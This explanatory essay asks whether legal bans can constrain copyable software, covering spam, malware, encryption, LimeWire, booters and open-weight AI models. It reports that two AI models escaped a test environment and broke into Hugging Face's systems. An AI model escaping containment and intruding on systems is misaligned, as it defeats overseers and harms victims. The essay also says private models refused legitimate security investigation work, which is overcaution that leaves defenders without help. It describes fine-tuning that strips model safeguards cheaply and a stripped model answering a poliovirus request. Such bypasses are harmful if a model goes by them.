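# Can legal bans constrain software that is cheap to copy?

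## What a ban on software forbids and how its success is measured

A ban on software is a law or court order that forbids people to make, publish, host, possess or use a kind of program, or to use it in a given way. Over the past few decades, governments have aimed such bans at spam, malicious software, strong encryption and programs that break the copy protection on films and music. Some are now considering similar rules for AI models that anyone can download. These bans are harder to enforce because anyone who has one copy of a program can make another for almost nothing. Some writers conclude that bans on copied software are futile. Others reply that a ban works by deterring casual users, even if determined ones still get the software. Still others want the law to apply before release, while there is only one copy to control.

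### Why a program is not like a gun or a drug

Somebody has to manufacture guns and drugs one unit at a time, so when customs officers seize a shipment of heroin, the smuggler must pay to replace it. The first copy of a program can take years of work, and a large AI model can require very expensive computing, but every later copy of either takes seconds or minutes and a little storage.

Goldfarb and Tucker (2017), in *Digital Economics*, a review of economic research on the internet, call goods of this kind non-rival, meaning that one person can consume them without leaving less for anyone else. They write that anyone can reproduce such goods at near zero cost and with no loss of quality, unless someone makes a legal or technical effort to prevent it. Sending a copy to another country costs about as little.

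Seizing a server therefore barely reduces the supply of a program, because every other copy remains intact and any of them can be installed on a new server. Enforcement also cannot raise the price of a program that people give away, as it can with a drug. It can, however, add friction, meaning the extra time, money, skill or risk involved in getting and using the software.

Digital technology has helped enforcers too. Goldfarb and Tucker list lower tracking costs among its effects, because it makes an individual's behaviour easy to follow. They also judge copyright law to be more important in digital markets, because digital goods can be copied at no cost. Cheap copying explains why a ban can rarely remove a program from the world, but only evidence can show whether a ban can change what people do with the program.

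### What a ban can forbid, and whom it can bind

A law can forbid making software, publishing it, hosting it for others, possessing it or using it, but few laws forbid all five. The American statute on copy protection, which the U.S. Copyright Office publishes as *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, forbids anyone to break a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. It also forbids anyone to manufacture, import, offer to the public, provide or traffic in tools for breaking such locks. It does not forbid simply possessing the tools. Where a lock controls copying and not access, the statute forbids only making and supplying tools to break it, and leaves the breaking itself to ordinary copyright law.

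A 2001 treaty, which the Council of Europe reprinted in *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025), nominally goes further. Article 6 requires member states to criminalise producing, selling, procuring, importing, distributing and possessing programs for breaking into or disabling computers, if the person intends a crime. But a state may opt out of everything in the article except the offence of selling or distributing passwords and access codes.

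The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* gives the drafters' reasons. Criminals need tools, and their demand creates a black market, so the law should act "at the source", before any attack. Dual-use software, such as security-testing tools, made the offence hard to define because it has both lawful and harmful uses. Prosecutors could almost never prove a case if the offence covered only programs with no lawful use, but if it covered every program, guilt would depend on the owner's state of mind alone. The drafters settled on programs designed or adapted "primarily" for crime, and exempted authorised security testing. They also read "making available" to include collecting links to such tools on a web page.

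A ban can bind authors, users or intermediaries. An intermediary is a business between the software and its user that the law can reach, such as a host, app store, bank, search engine or cloud provider. Authors may be anonymous or abroad, and users may number in the millions, but intermediaries are fewer and have offices, bank accounts and something to lose. The campaign against "booters" relied heavily on intermediaries. Booters are websites that charge a few dollars a month to knock targets of the customer's choice offline by flooding them with traffic, which is called a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, describe how PayPal closed booters' accounts, how hosting and domain-name companies redirected seized addresses to a police page, and how British police asked Google to drop booters from its search results. Such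 seizures and removals are called takedowns. Redirecting a web address cuts the seller off from customers, but it doesn't delete any copies of the attack software.

### Four regimes, one of them unlike the rest

Anti-spam laws regulate the sending of unwanted commercial messages. The American CAN-SPAM Act bars false sender information. The FTC, which enforces the act, puts the penalties at up to $53,088 per email. But the act sets conditions on unsolicited email "instead of an outright ban", as the legal reference service Practical Law notes.

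Laws against malware and attack tools make it a crime to produce, trade or, in some cases, possess programs for attacking computers. The Convention on Cybercrime is the international model for these laws, and police enforce the national versions through arrests and takedowns.

Encryption export controls require anyone sending strong cryptographic software abroad to get a government licence first. The United States classed such software with munitions until 1996, and officials treated posting it on the internet as an export.

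Bans on circumvention tools cover software or devices that defeat a technical lock on a copyrighted work. The American ban dates from 1998 and has exceptions, including ones for security testing and encryption research.

Spam law forbids a use of lawful software, while the other regimes restrict the software itself. A spammer's mail program may be the same one that a shop uses for its newsletter, and nobody proposes to remove it from circulation. The record on spam can therefore show whether law changes conduct when the tool stays legal and free, but not whether law can suppress a tool. There are minor exceptions, such as the Australian Government's *Spam Act 2003*, which also forbids people to supply, acquire or use software that harvests email addresses in bulk.

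### Open weights, fine-tunes and distillation

A current AI model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, whose values are set during training. When a developer keeps the file private, users reach the model through a website or a programming interface, and the developer can change or withdraw it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and change the model.

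In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), Casper, O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the difference between private and open-weight models with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its private model GPT-4o, then went back to the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI had no way to recall its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month from a single site. Casper and colleagues write that a developer can make an open model much less accessible by no longer offering it, but that nothing reliably stops people from using and sharing the copies they have.

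A fine-tune is a version of a model made by training it further on a small dataset, at a small fraction of the original cost. Most fine-tunes are harmless adaptations to a language or a trade. Some undo the training that made a model refuse dangerous requests, and Casper and colleagues put the number of openly shared text models with disabled safeguards in the thousands. Developers are looking for ways to make models resistant to this, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, people who know how to fine-tune a model can often remove such protections.

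Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It requires only those outputs, so a rule against publishing weights would not prevent it.

The legal options for AI models resemble the older regimes. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), lists several: prohibiting wide distribution, controlling exports, licensing the firms that receive weights, limiting access through interfaces, and staging a release so that access widens only as the developer learns how people use the model. The first two closely resemble measures in the law on circumvention tools and on encryption. Staged release has no real counterpart in any of the four older regimes.

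### Existence, ease of access, prevalence and harm

People who argue over whether a ban "worked" are often measuring different things. One is existence, or whether a working copy survives anywhere. Another is ease of access, or how easily an ordinary person can find the software and get it to run. Prevalence is how many people have or use it. Harm is the damage they do with it, in stolen money, lost sales, crashed servers or injured people.

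The file-sharing program LimeWire shows how far these can diverge. Millions of people used it to swap music, mostly without the copyright owners' permission. On 26 October 2010 a federal court in New York ordered the company behind it to stop distributing the program and to disable the copies already in use. Within weeks an unauthorised "Pirate Edition" appeared, with features that the company had charged for. A court order closed the website that offered it, but MTLR's *LimeWire Pirates* (2010) recounts that the program kept circulating through other file-sharing networks. The order therefore failed almost at once if success means that the program no longer exists.

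Prevalence, by contrast, fell after LimeWire closed. *Music Piracy Down After LimeWire Closure* reports the market research firm NPD's finding that the share of American internet users who took music from file-sharing networks fell from 12% in the third quarter of 2010 to 9% in the fourth. There was some displacement, the move of a banned activity to another tool, service or country. MacTech's *With LimeWire shuttered peer to peer music sharing declines* (2011) reports that LimeWire's share of those file-sharers dropped from 56% to 32% while that of a rival, FrostWire, rose from 10% to 21%. These shares overstate the displacement because the total was shrinking. As a share of all American internet users, LimeWire fell from about 6.7% to about 2.9% and FrostWire rose from about 1.2% to 1.9%, so FrostWire's gain was less than a fifth of LimeWire's loss.

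The order was effective because the company could disable copies of LimeWire already installed on users' computers. According to Freedom to Tinker, a technology policy blog at Princeton, recent versions had a feature that shut the program down until the user installed an update. The company announced an update but never released one. Few developers of banned software have such a feature, and fewer would use it.

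File-sharing had been declining since 2007, when NPD put it at 16%, so part of the drop would have happened anyway. But that earlier decline was much slower, at four points in almost three years compared with three points in one quarter. LimeWire also ran for the first weeks of that last quarter, so the measured drop is probably too small. NPD counted people who download music, not sales that record companies lost, so the survey doesn't measure harm.

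Harm can also return to its earlier level while use of the targeted service stays low. Vu and colleagues found that after the booter seizures of December 2022, many of the sites came back within days but drew only a fraction of their old traffic. The worldwide volume of attacks still returned to normal within about six weeks.

### Why the record is hard to read

Researchers seldom have an unaffected group to compare with, because a national law usually binds everyone in the country from the same day and the software it covers crosses borders. Britain provides a partial exception. For six months from December 2017, British police paid for Google advertisements warning people who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Vu and colleagues report that attacks on British targets levelled off in that period while attacks on other countries kept rising. This comparison works only to the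 extent that British customers attack British targets, because the advertisements were shown to people searching in Britain but attacks were counted by the victim's country. Before-and-after counts can also mislead, because police tend to schedule takedowns for Christmas, when online gaming and attacks both increase, and the counts then mix the effect of the police with the effect of the holidays.

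Technical defences improve in the same years as laws take effect, which makes the effect of the laws hard to isolate. Spam filters, for example, kept improving throughout the life of the spam statutes. In 2021, network operators began a joint effort to block traffic with forged sender addresses, which a common type of denial-of-service attack depends on. The security firm Netscout reported 17% fewer attacks of that type in 2022 than in 2021 and credited the operators (Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2024, *The Age of DDoScovery*). The large booter seizures came in December 2022, while this effort was under way. Crediting the police with the whole difference between 2021 and 2023 would therefore overstate the effect of the seizures.

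Banned activity is also hard to observe. When a large hacking forum closed its booter section in 2016, the trade scattered into private chat channels, where outsiders see less of it. Victims may also conceal attacks or never notice them. The National Academies' *Cybercrime Classification and Measurement* (2025) names underreporting as one of the main obstacles to counting cybercrime in the United States, where at least 13 federal agencies collect relevant data without a common definition. It is also unclear what counts as a single offence. An attack that locks a hospital's computers could be counted once, once for each machine, or once for each patient who missed treatment. The use of open-weight models is even harder to measure, because a downloaded model runs on the user's own hardware without sending usage data to anyone. Download counts are public, but they don't show how many people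 use a model or what they do with it.

Much of the remaining data comes from companies that sell protection. Hiesgen and colleagues examined 24 reports on denial-of-service attacks from 22 such firms and concluded that their main purpose was to promote the firms' products. Some reports selected the figures that made the threat look worst, and none fully explained how the firm identified attacks. For attacks that use forged addresses, two reports showed an increase and three showed a decrease. The researchers then compared ten data sets from universities and industry, covering 2019 to 2023, and found that they disagreed more than they agreed. A single vendor's annual total is therefore weak evidence of whether a ban worked. The evidence is much stronger when several data sets, collected by different people using different methods, show a sudden change soon after a known date. For this reason,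 Vu and colleagues checked the booter takedowns against attack records from academic sensors, a security company and the booters' own published counts.

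## The view that bans cannot hold back copied software

The most detailed case for this view concerned music and films, though it applies equally to programs. In 2002, when record companies were suing file-sharing services, Biddle, England and two colleagues at Microsoft concluded in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* that technical locks and lawsuits probably could not stop people from sharing copies in the long run. They used "darknet", which now usually means hidden websites, for every means of sharing copies, from file-sharing programs to discs that friends hand to each other.

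### How one leaked copy can supply everyone

The argument rests on three assumptions:

- Some copies will leak. Anything that reaches a mass audience will reach at least a few people in a form they can copy, because some expert will break the lock or someone will get hold of the work before the publisher locks it.
- People will copy whatever they can, if it interests them.
- Fast connections link these people to one another.

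If all three hold, the expert has to succeed only once, because everyone who receives the unlocked copy can pass it on without any skill. A lock that stops 99.9% of buyers therefore protects the work only until the first leak. The same goes for tools that break locks. Biddle and colleagues give the example of DeCSS, a program for unlocking DVDs, which spread around the world although American law forbade making it.

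Biddle and colleagues then asked what the law could attack. A sharing network needs ways to add and send files, devices to play them on, storage, and a means of search. Ordinary computers, disks and internet connections provide most of these. The exception is a central index that lets strangers find each other's files, and the courts had effectively closed the music service Napster by targeting its index. Biddle and colleagues still predicted that "the darknet-genie will not be put back into the bottle". They expected that if global indexes disappeared, sharing would retreat into groups of friends. Since most people belong to several groups, a popular file would still travel from a dormitory to a family to a workplace, and the police could hardly observe encrypted sharing among people who know each other.

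The assumption about leaks covers only widely distributed works, and the paper explicitly excludes military and industrial secrets, so it doesn't show that a private AI model must leak. The assumption does hold for an open-weight model from the day its developer releases it.

The paper's argument is also more cautious than its best-known line suggests. When a court made Napster block copyrighted songs, its library shrank and its users left. Biddle and colleagues thought that networks of friends would give poorer service than a global network, and that if these groups were isolated from each other, even weak copy protection would be "highly effective". They also observed that only very determined or price-sensitive people would download a film they could rent for a few dollars. How much a ban or copy protection reduces copying therefore depends on how quickly and widely copies spread, and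 they called for studies to measure this.

### Who obeys a ban

A second argument, common in the encryption debate of the 1990s, is that people who intend harm will ignore the law, so it burdens only harmless users. In 1998 the United States restricted exports of encryption products with keys longer than 56 bits (a longer key is harder to guess). In *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, Wolfe (1998) called the controls "futile" because anyone abroad could download strong encryption free from sites outside American jurisdiction. When the browser company Netscape published its source code in March 1998, it left out the encryption routines so that the export rules would not apply. Within fifteen hours, a group of Australian and British programmers had a version with strong encryption ready to distribute.

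Wolfe concluded that criminals and terrorists were "unaffected by the rules" while American cryptographers remained "bound in red tape". People planning capital crimes would not worry about breaking a cryptography law. If the law required encryption that the police could open, criminals could encrypt a message with a strong program first and then encrypt the result with the approved kind.

The argument came up again in 2016, when American officials sought access to encrypted data. ITIF's *Restricting Encryption Will Hurt Security and Economy, Won't Stop Terrorists* (2016) argued that determined criminals would turn to open-source software or foreign providers. The Intercept's *New Survey Suggests U.S. Encryption Ban Would Just Send Market Overseas* (2016) reported that a survey of encryption products suggested the same.

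In the summer of 2026, American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Open Source For You's *Open-Weight AI Leaves Washington Facing A Ban It Cannot Enforce*, called a ban "ultimately impossible" because the weights are freely available online. He added that a ban could raise free-speech issues, although Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech. The AI reporter Tony Peng wrote that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban "would only stop legitimate American companies and researchers".

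In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) quotes Peng and disagrees. MacCarthy replies that opponents of gun control make much the same argument, yet gun bans have improved public safety. This comparison is weak, because guns can't be copied the way software can. MacCarthy argues more convincingly that people who want a dangerous model have to download it from a platform such as Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, or run it on a cloud company's servers, and that both are subject to American law. This is roughly true of the largest models but much less true of small ones, which people can pass on privately and run on their own computers.

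The argument also assumes that the people who do harm are determined users. This is plausible for terrorists but doubtful for the customers of booters, since attacks on British targets levelled off during the police's advertising campaign. The argument may therefore hold for only some kinds of software.

### Punishing conduct instead

If bans on software mostly restrict harmless users, the law could punish harmful acts instead. JP Schnapper-Casteras, in an essay for the Atlantic Council, wants regulators and prosecutors to "focus on conduct, not code". One reason is that it is unclear whether a ban on Chinese models would cover an American company running such a model on its own servers, a version that an American startup had improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. A law against fraud avoids this problem because it applies whatever model the fraudster used.

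Schnapper-Casteras would have the government prosecute credential fraud and trade-secret theft, and decline to buy products it distrusts. But Schnapper-Casteras also accepts limits on prohibited entities' access to advanced chips and large-scale computing. Those limits apply before anyone has misused a model, so the proposal goes beyond responding to misconduct. The essay cites the campaign against strong encryption as an earlier rush to prohibit a technology, but that campaign never produced an outright ban, as Schnapper-Casteras notes, so it cannot show that bans fail.

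The author is a partner and general counsel at a venture capital firm that invests in AI, which is a reason to check the argument but not to dismiss it. Spam law already regulates conduct in this way, so its record is the nearest available test of the proposal. A drawback of conduct rules is that someone must detect the offence and find the offender, which is difficult when a model runs on a private machine.

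### Where the users go

A ban might also make matters worse by moving activity that auditors can partly see to places where they can hardly see it. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) predicts three consequences if governments severely restrict open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative. People would use AI secretly through informal channels, countries without their own computing would depend more on foreign cloud companies, and demand would move to providers outside Western regulation.

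Gomes cites evidence from two related fields. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools.

Both findings show that people evade restrictions, but neither shows how much use moved elsewhere and how much stopped. The value of smuggled chips means little unless it is compared with the value of the chips that buyers would have obtained under free trade. In the survey, a company of 10,000 people would count towards the 69% if it suspected a handful of them of breaking its rules. The survey also covered employers' rules rather than laws, which carry heavier penalties. Where displacement has been measured, it can be small,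 as it was from LimeWire to FrostWire.

Gomes argues cautiously that restriction "may" reduce visibility without a proportional reduction in risk, and that monitored cloud services with subsidised access would keep more users visible. Gomes still wants open-weight models to be regulated, and proposes building safeguards into the chips that run them. One reason is that restricting open weights would not fix a related weakness in private models. Researchers removed the safety training of a private OpenAI model by fine-tuning it through the company's own interface, with as few as ten examples and for less than $0.20.

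### What a ban would cost

Many companies oppose restrictions mainly because of the drawbacks. More than 200 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter dated 24 July 2026. They concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they still reject prohibition. They argue that open models lower prices, free customers from dependence on one supplier, and give defenders tools comparable to those of attackers, while premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas".

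The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* points out that most of the large technology companies behind the letter have business interests in open models. Microsoft and Google, for example, sell access to them. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not sign, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wrote that such bans are not useful.

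Nearly 200 startups warned that a ban on Chinese models would put hundreds of firms out of business (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). In a survey they cited, nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. That shows how many would have to change something, but not how many would fail, which depends on the price and quality of the substitutes.

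An incident in July 2026 supports the claim about defenders. Two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) reports that private models refused much of the work when Hugging Face's staff investigated, because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one. The staff finished the job with a version of a Chinese open-weight model. A blanket ban would have taken that tool away, though a ban with an exception for security work, like the one in the American law on circumvention tools, might not have.

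### Copies, use and costs

People who hold this view tend to combine three claims: nobody can erase the copies, nobody can reduce their use, and a ban does more harm than good.

The first claim is very well supported for anything that many people have downloaded, and hardly anyone disputes it, but it does not imply the second. A surviving copy keeps use high only if people can find it easily, can run it, and want it enough to accept the legal risk. LimeWire survived in a pirate edition while file-sharing as a whole fell. In a similar case from Wolfe's own paper, export versions of Microsoft Word and Excel came with weakened 40-bit encryption. Wolfe thought the export controls' greatest effect was to lower the quality of American encryption. Strong encryption was free to download, yet the law still determined what encryption was built into the software people used every day.

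Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. By contrast, Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI* predicts that a hurried ban is "bound to fail" because nobody can recall downloaded weights, but this follows only if a ban must recall them to succeed.

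The way people use Chinese models is another reason to keep the two claims apart. Open Source For You reports that these models account for 45–46% of the business traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to models running on other companies' servers. A government could order such a service to drop a model without touching anyone's downloaded copy. Chan (2026), in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, says the models are popular because they offer about 90% of the capability of American ones at a fraction of the cost. Customers who chose a model for its price and convenience would probably stop using it if it became expensive and illegal.

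The claim that a ban would ruin startups also conflicts with the claim that it would not reduce use. A ban can ruin startups only if they obey it, and if they obey it, use falls. Peng's prediction that a ban would stop legitimate companies likewise implies that use would fall. The Brookings commentary compares a ban on Chinese models to the American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices and less choice, but the tariffs could have these effects only by keeping the cars out.

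To be consistent, proponents of this view would have to accept that bans can reduce use. They could still argue that bans greatly reduce harmless use but barely reduce harmful use, so society gives up a lot for little safety. This is a serious argument, and whether it is right depends on who does the harm and how easily a ban would deter them.

### What would count against the view

If the total number of users, including those who switched to substitutes, fell soon after a ban, with no similar drop where the ban did not apply, that would be evidence that use can fall. The drop would also have to last, because Biddle and colleagues allowed for "short-term impediments". Unless someone fixes in advance how long the short term is, a defender of their view can call any decline temporary. A few years without recovery would be strong evidence against the view.

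The claim that only the law-abiding obey bans would be hard to defend if harm fell after a ban, or if many offenders gave up when the software became harder to get. The claim about costs would be weaker if firms that lost access to a model switched to another cheaply.

A broad ban on open-weight AI remains untested. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reported in October that the United States was relying on procurement bans, technical defences and domestic competition instead of a blanket ban. The effect of a ban would also be hard to measure. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely but that much of this use is hard to track. Traffic through hosting services would probably fall visibly after a ban, but it would also fall if users moved the models to their own machines, as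 Gomes predicts, so hosting data alone could not show whether the ban had reduced use.

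## The view that bans work by making software harder to get and use

People who expect bans to work usually concede that copies will survive. They care about how many people keep using the software, and they think the law can reduce that number by making it harder to find and run. The argument grew out of a debate over the early internet. In the 1990s, many enthusiasts believed that national laws could not govern a network without borders, and in 2006 two American law professors, Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu, published a book disputing this.

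### Governing through the businesses in between

*Who Controls the Internet?*, by Goldsmith and Wu, describes HavenCo, a company that in 1999 began installing servers on Sealand, a disused wartime gun tower in the North Sea, six miles from Britain. It offered space to gambling sites, pornographers, tax evaders and anyone else who wanted to avoid governments, and promised that their data would be "physically secure against any legal action". The venture failed even though nobody raided the tower. *The Middle Lane on the Information Superhighway*, Gannon's 2007 review of the book, explains that HavenCo still needed credit-card companies to handle payments, telephone and satellite companies to carry the data, and internet providers to deliver it, and could not reach its customers without their cooperation.

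A company with property in a country is even easier to control. In 2000 a French court ordered Yahoo to keep people in France away from its auctions of Nazi memorabilia, which are illegal there. *Enforcing Law Online* (Kerr, 2007), another review of the book, recounts that Yahoo said it could not block only French visitors. Yahoo took the auctions down for everyone when it risked losing its assets in France.

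Goldsmith and Wu conclude that "government controls need not be perfect to be effective". They wrote this about Chinese censorship, which skilled users could evade. In their view, the censors only had to put any democratic movement at a serious disadvantage, not end all talk of democracy. Gannon compares such controls to a speed limit, which keeps most drivers from going far above it even though some ignore it.

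Bambauer (2012), also a law professor, notes that few people in censored countries use programs such as Tor, which let them reach blocked sites and are free for anyone to download. Bambauer's explanation is that users fear attention from the authorities and that many find special software hard to install and update. Another reason may be that some people don't want to read what the government blocks, so judging by Tor's low use would probably overestimate how much friction deters people who really want something.

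Kerr accepts that law can work online but thinks Goldsmith and Wu chose favourable cases, many of them about companies, and lists nine counterexamples. Internet gambling, for example, was illegal in every American state, yet millions of Americans gambled online and about 2,000 sites took in some $6 billion. The case shows that a ban does little by itself if the websites stay online and can still take credit card payments.

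How much evasion a ban can withstand depends on its purpose. Kerr thinks modest compliance is enough for copyright, because sellers only need enough paying customers to keep producing. He thinks Chinese censorship, however, would fail if millions of people evaded it, while Bambauer thinks it succeeds if it stops most people. Their disagreement is smaller than it seems, because China had more than 100 million internet users in 2005, so several million evaders would still have been a small minority.

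### How a ban loses users

Most people take software from the first place they look, and some never choose it at all. Just Security reports that the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf include models from the Chinese company Zhipu, so a programmer could use one without having looked for it. Ordering the two toolmakers to remove the models would end that use at once, except among the few programmers who cared enough to install a model themselves. Removing a file from a popular download site would likewise stop everyone who would not search further.

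A ban also adds legal risk, especially for companies. A company has assets to lose, and its auditors and customers may ask what software it runs. A person running a program at home is much less likely to be caught. Bambauer compares a circumvention tool to a flashlight, which helps its owner see but also makes the owner easier to spot. Officials can create some of this risk without a ban. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* lists measures that American officials floated in the summer of 2026, including warning letters from financial regulators and appearances before hostile congressional committees.

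Cutting off payment hurts software sellers, as it does in the spam trade. Free software has no sales to block, but running it can still cost money. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, dozens of times the memory of an ordinary laptop. Most users therefore have to rent computers or pay a company to run the model for them, and a ban can reach both kinds of supplier.

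Banned software also tends to lose its official updates, its documentation and the people who answer questions about it. This matters a great deal to a business, which will want a newer model within months, but much less to someone who wants help with one dangerous task, because an old copy can still do everything it could at release.

Users weigh this trouble against the best alternative. Kerr summarises Goldsmith and Wu as arguing that lawsuits against file-sharing companies and thousands of their users put "a serious dent" in file-sharing and prepared the way for Apple's iTunes store. Kerr, however, counts the continued heavy use of file-sharing among the law's failures. Still, the lawsuits and the store reinforced each other, since listeners who gave up on file-sharing could buy the same songs legally. A ban should drive away the most users where a legal substitute is nearly as good,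 and casual users should leave first because they have the least patience.

### Which uses of AI models a ban could reach

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants to ban only those open-weight models that fail a safety test. Besides guns, MacCarthy points to copyright infringement and child abuse images, which governments outlaw even though some offenders ignore the law. The images are a better comparison than guns because they are as easy to copy as software. Copies still circulate, but few people would call the ban on them pointless for that reason.

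However, MacCarthy gives no figures for how much that ban has reduced the number of viewers or the abuse. Abuse images also have no legitimate customers, whereas a capable model that failed a safety test might have thousands of harmless business users, who would lose something under a ban and would lobby against it.

MacCarthy expects a ban to drive dangerous models underground and make them "as unattractive (if not unavailable) to ordinary companies and users" as other goods on the dark web, such as stolen credit cards, illegal weapons and tools for cyberattacks. Ordinary companies stay away from those markets, but criminals buy there regularly. The comparison therefore supports the claim that a ban would make dangerous models less widely used much more strongly than the claim that it would reduce harm.

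Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who writes about AI, made a similar distinction in June 2026, saying that an American ban could end corporate use and hosting of the models, but not downloads. This is plausible for companies under American law, and it would be a large change because much of the current use is corporate.

A host in another country could keep serving American individuals. MacCarthy sees these offshore services and users as the real enforcement problem, and wants the United States to solve it by cooperating with other countries, above all China. The two governments already work together against child-abuse networks and online scam centres. Cooperating on AI would be harder, because China would have to act against its own leading companies' products. As leverage, MacCarthy proposes that the United States give access to its market only to models that meet its safety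 rules.

### An invented example

Suppose 100,000 people want a certain tool. Most are casual users, some are persistent and will put up with a fair amount of trouble, and ten are determined. The figures in the table are invented, only to show how the arithmetic works.

| Group | People who want the tool | Share the ban stops | People who still use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 95,000 | 90% | 9,500 |
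| Persistent | 4,990 | 30% | 3,493 |
| Determined | 10 | 0% | 10 |
| Total | 100,000 | 87% | 13,003 |

Use falls by 87%, but all ten determined users still have the tool. People who think bans are futile and people who favour them can agree on these facts. They disagree about whether the ten determined users matter more than the 86,997 people who gave up.

That depends on who does the harm. Let *c*, *p* and *d* be the shares of all harm that casual, persistent and determined users do before the ban, and assume that people within a group do equal harm. The share of harm that the ban prevents is then

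0.9*c* + 0.3*p* + 0*d*.

If every user does the same amount of harm, each group's share of the harm matches its size, and harm falls by 87%, the same as use. Music piracy is roughly like this, since no single downloader costs the record companies very much. If the ten determined users do 99% of the harm and everyone else shares the remaining 1% equally, harm falls by less than 1%. In a case between these extremes, where casual users do 10% of the harm, persistent users 80% and determined users 10%, harm falls by 33%. That is a worthwhile reduction, but much smaller than the fall in use.

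The example also treats the percentages as fixed, but they would change. Kerr argues that observers can judge a law's success online only in the near term, because enforcers and evaders keep responding to each other. A modest measure may persuade the general public to comply while prompting dedicated users to find a way around it. If one of them publishes an easy installer, casual users can come back, and the 90% in the table shrinks.

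### When a few users can do most of the harm

In a third review of the book, Movius (2007) objects that Goldsmith and Wu dismiss the skilled users who escape Chinese censorship, although those users may be crucial. The objection has some force for politics, but a political movement also needs a large audience, which censorship can deny it. The objection is stronger for dangerous tools, because an attacker who wants to spread a disease or shut down a power grid needs no audience.

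Kerr reaches a similar conclusion by asking when online laws tend to succeed. They are most likely to work when they target businesses, need only moderate compliance and rely on cheap, politically acceptable measures, and least likely to work when they target dedicated wrongdoers, need almost perfect compliance and require very expensive enforcement. A ban meant to keep a mass-casualty weapon from ten determined people would target dedicated wrongdoers and need almost perfect compliance, and it might also be very expensive to enforce.

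The same ban could still clear a model out of American companies, but those companies are mostly not the users anyone fears. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that "protectionist bans" on Chinese models would not address his most serious national security concerns.

Police can pursue determined users one at a time, but this is slow. Goldsmith and Wu describe Alexey Ivanov, a Russian hacker who broke into American companies' networks and demanded money. The FBI invented a security firm, invited Ivanov to the United States for a job trial, recorded his passwords as he showed off his skills, and arrested him. Few cases get this much attention. Kerr found that American prosecutors charged only 94 people under the main federal hacking law in 2004.

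### Dangerous people with little skill

Defenders of bans reply that many people who would do serious harm are neither skilled nor patient. MacCarthy describes a test by Andrew Yoon, research director of the nonprofit CivAI. Yoon told a Chinese open-weight model with its safeguards removed that he wanted to start a pandemic, and asked how to make poliovirus in a laboratory. The model answered, and asking took no skill. The anecdote does not show whether the answer was correct or whether a beginner could have carried it out.

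Suppose that, in the invented example, 90 of the 95,000 casual users also want to do serious harm. Together with the ten determined users, that makes 100 dangerous people. If the ban stops 90% of those 90 casual users, nine remain, and the total falls from 100 to 19. That would be a major gain in safety even though every determined user escaped the ban.

The result depends on malicious people giving up as easily as everyone else. They may not, because a person who wants to kill has a stronger motive than a person who wants a free program. If the ban stopped only 30% of the 90, the same share as for persistent users, 73 dangerous people would still have the tool.

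The tool must also supply the skill these people lack. If an attack also takes a well-equipped laboratory and years of practice, a beginner with the tool isn't very dangerous, and taking it away prevents little. The reply is more convincing for harms that need only the software, such as making a fake nude picture of a classmate.

The banned tool must also stay hard to get, which it won't if skilled people do the difficult part for others, as booter operators do for their customers. MacCarthy notes that removing a model's safeguards sometimes takes only minutes, and whoever does it can share the result with people who couldn't do it themselves. A ban then has to make these suppliers hard to reach, as well as the original developer.

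Finally, the ban works only if the beginner has no legal alternative that is just as useful for the crime. If a beginner could get the same help from a private model still on sale, perhaps by fine-tuning away its safeguards, banning the open model would change which model the beginner used but not reduce the danger much.

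## The view that law should act before release, not on copies

Both of these arguments concern what the law can do once copies of a program are circulating. People who hold a third view think the law is most likely to work before then. They would regulate the few organisations able to make a dangerous AI model, and decide before release whether the public may have it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued for a version of this in a July 2026 statement, in which he also rejected a ban on Chinese open-weight models.

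### Few makers and one release

Anyone with some skill and a laptop can write a simple attack tool, so no regulator can supervise everyone who might. Training a leading AI model from scratch, however, takes thousands of specialised chips and more money than most companies have, so a regulator can know who the developers are and examine a model while its developer holds the only copy. After an open release, the regulator has to deal with everyone who downloaded it.

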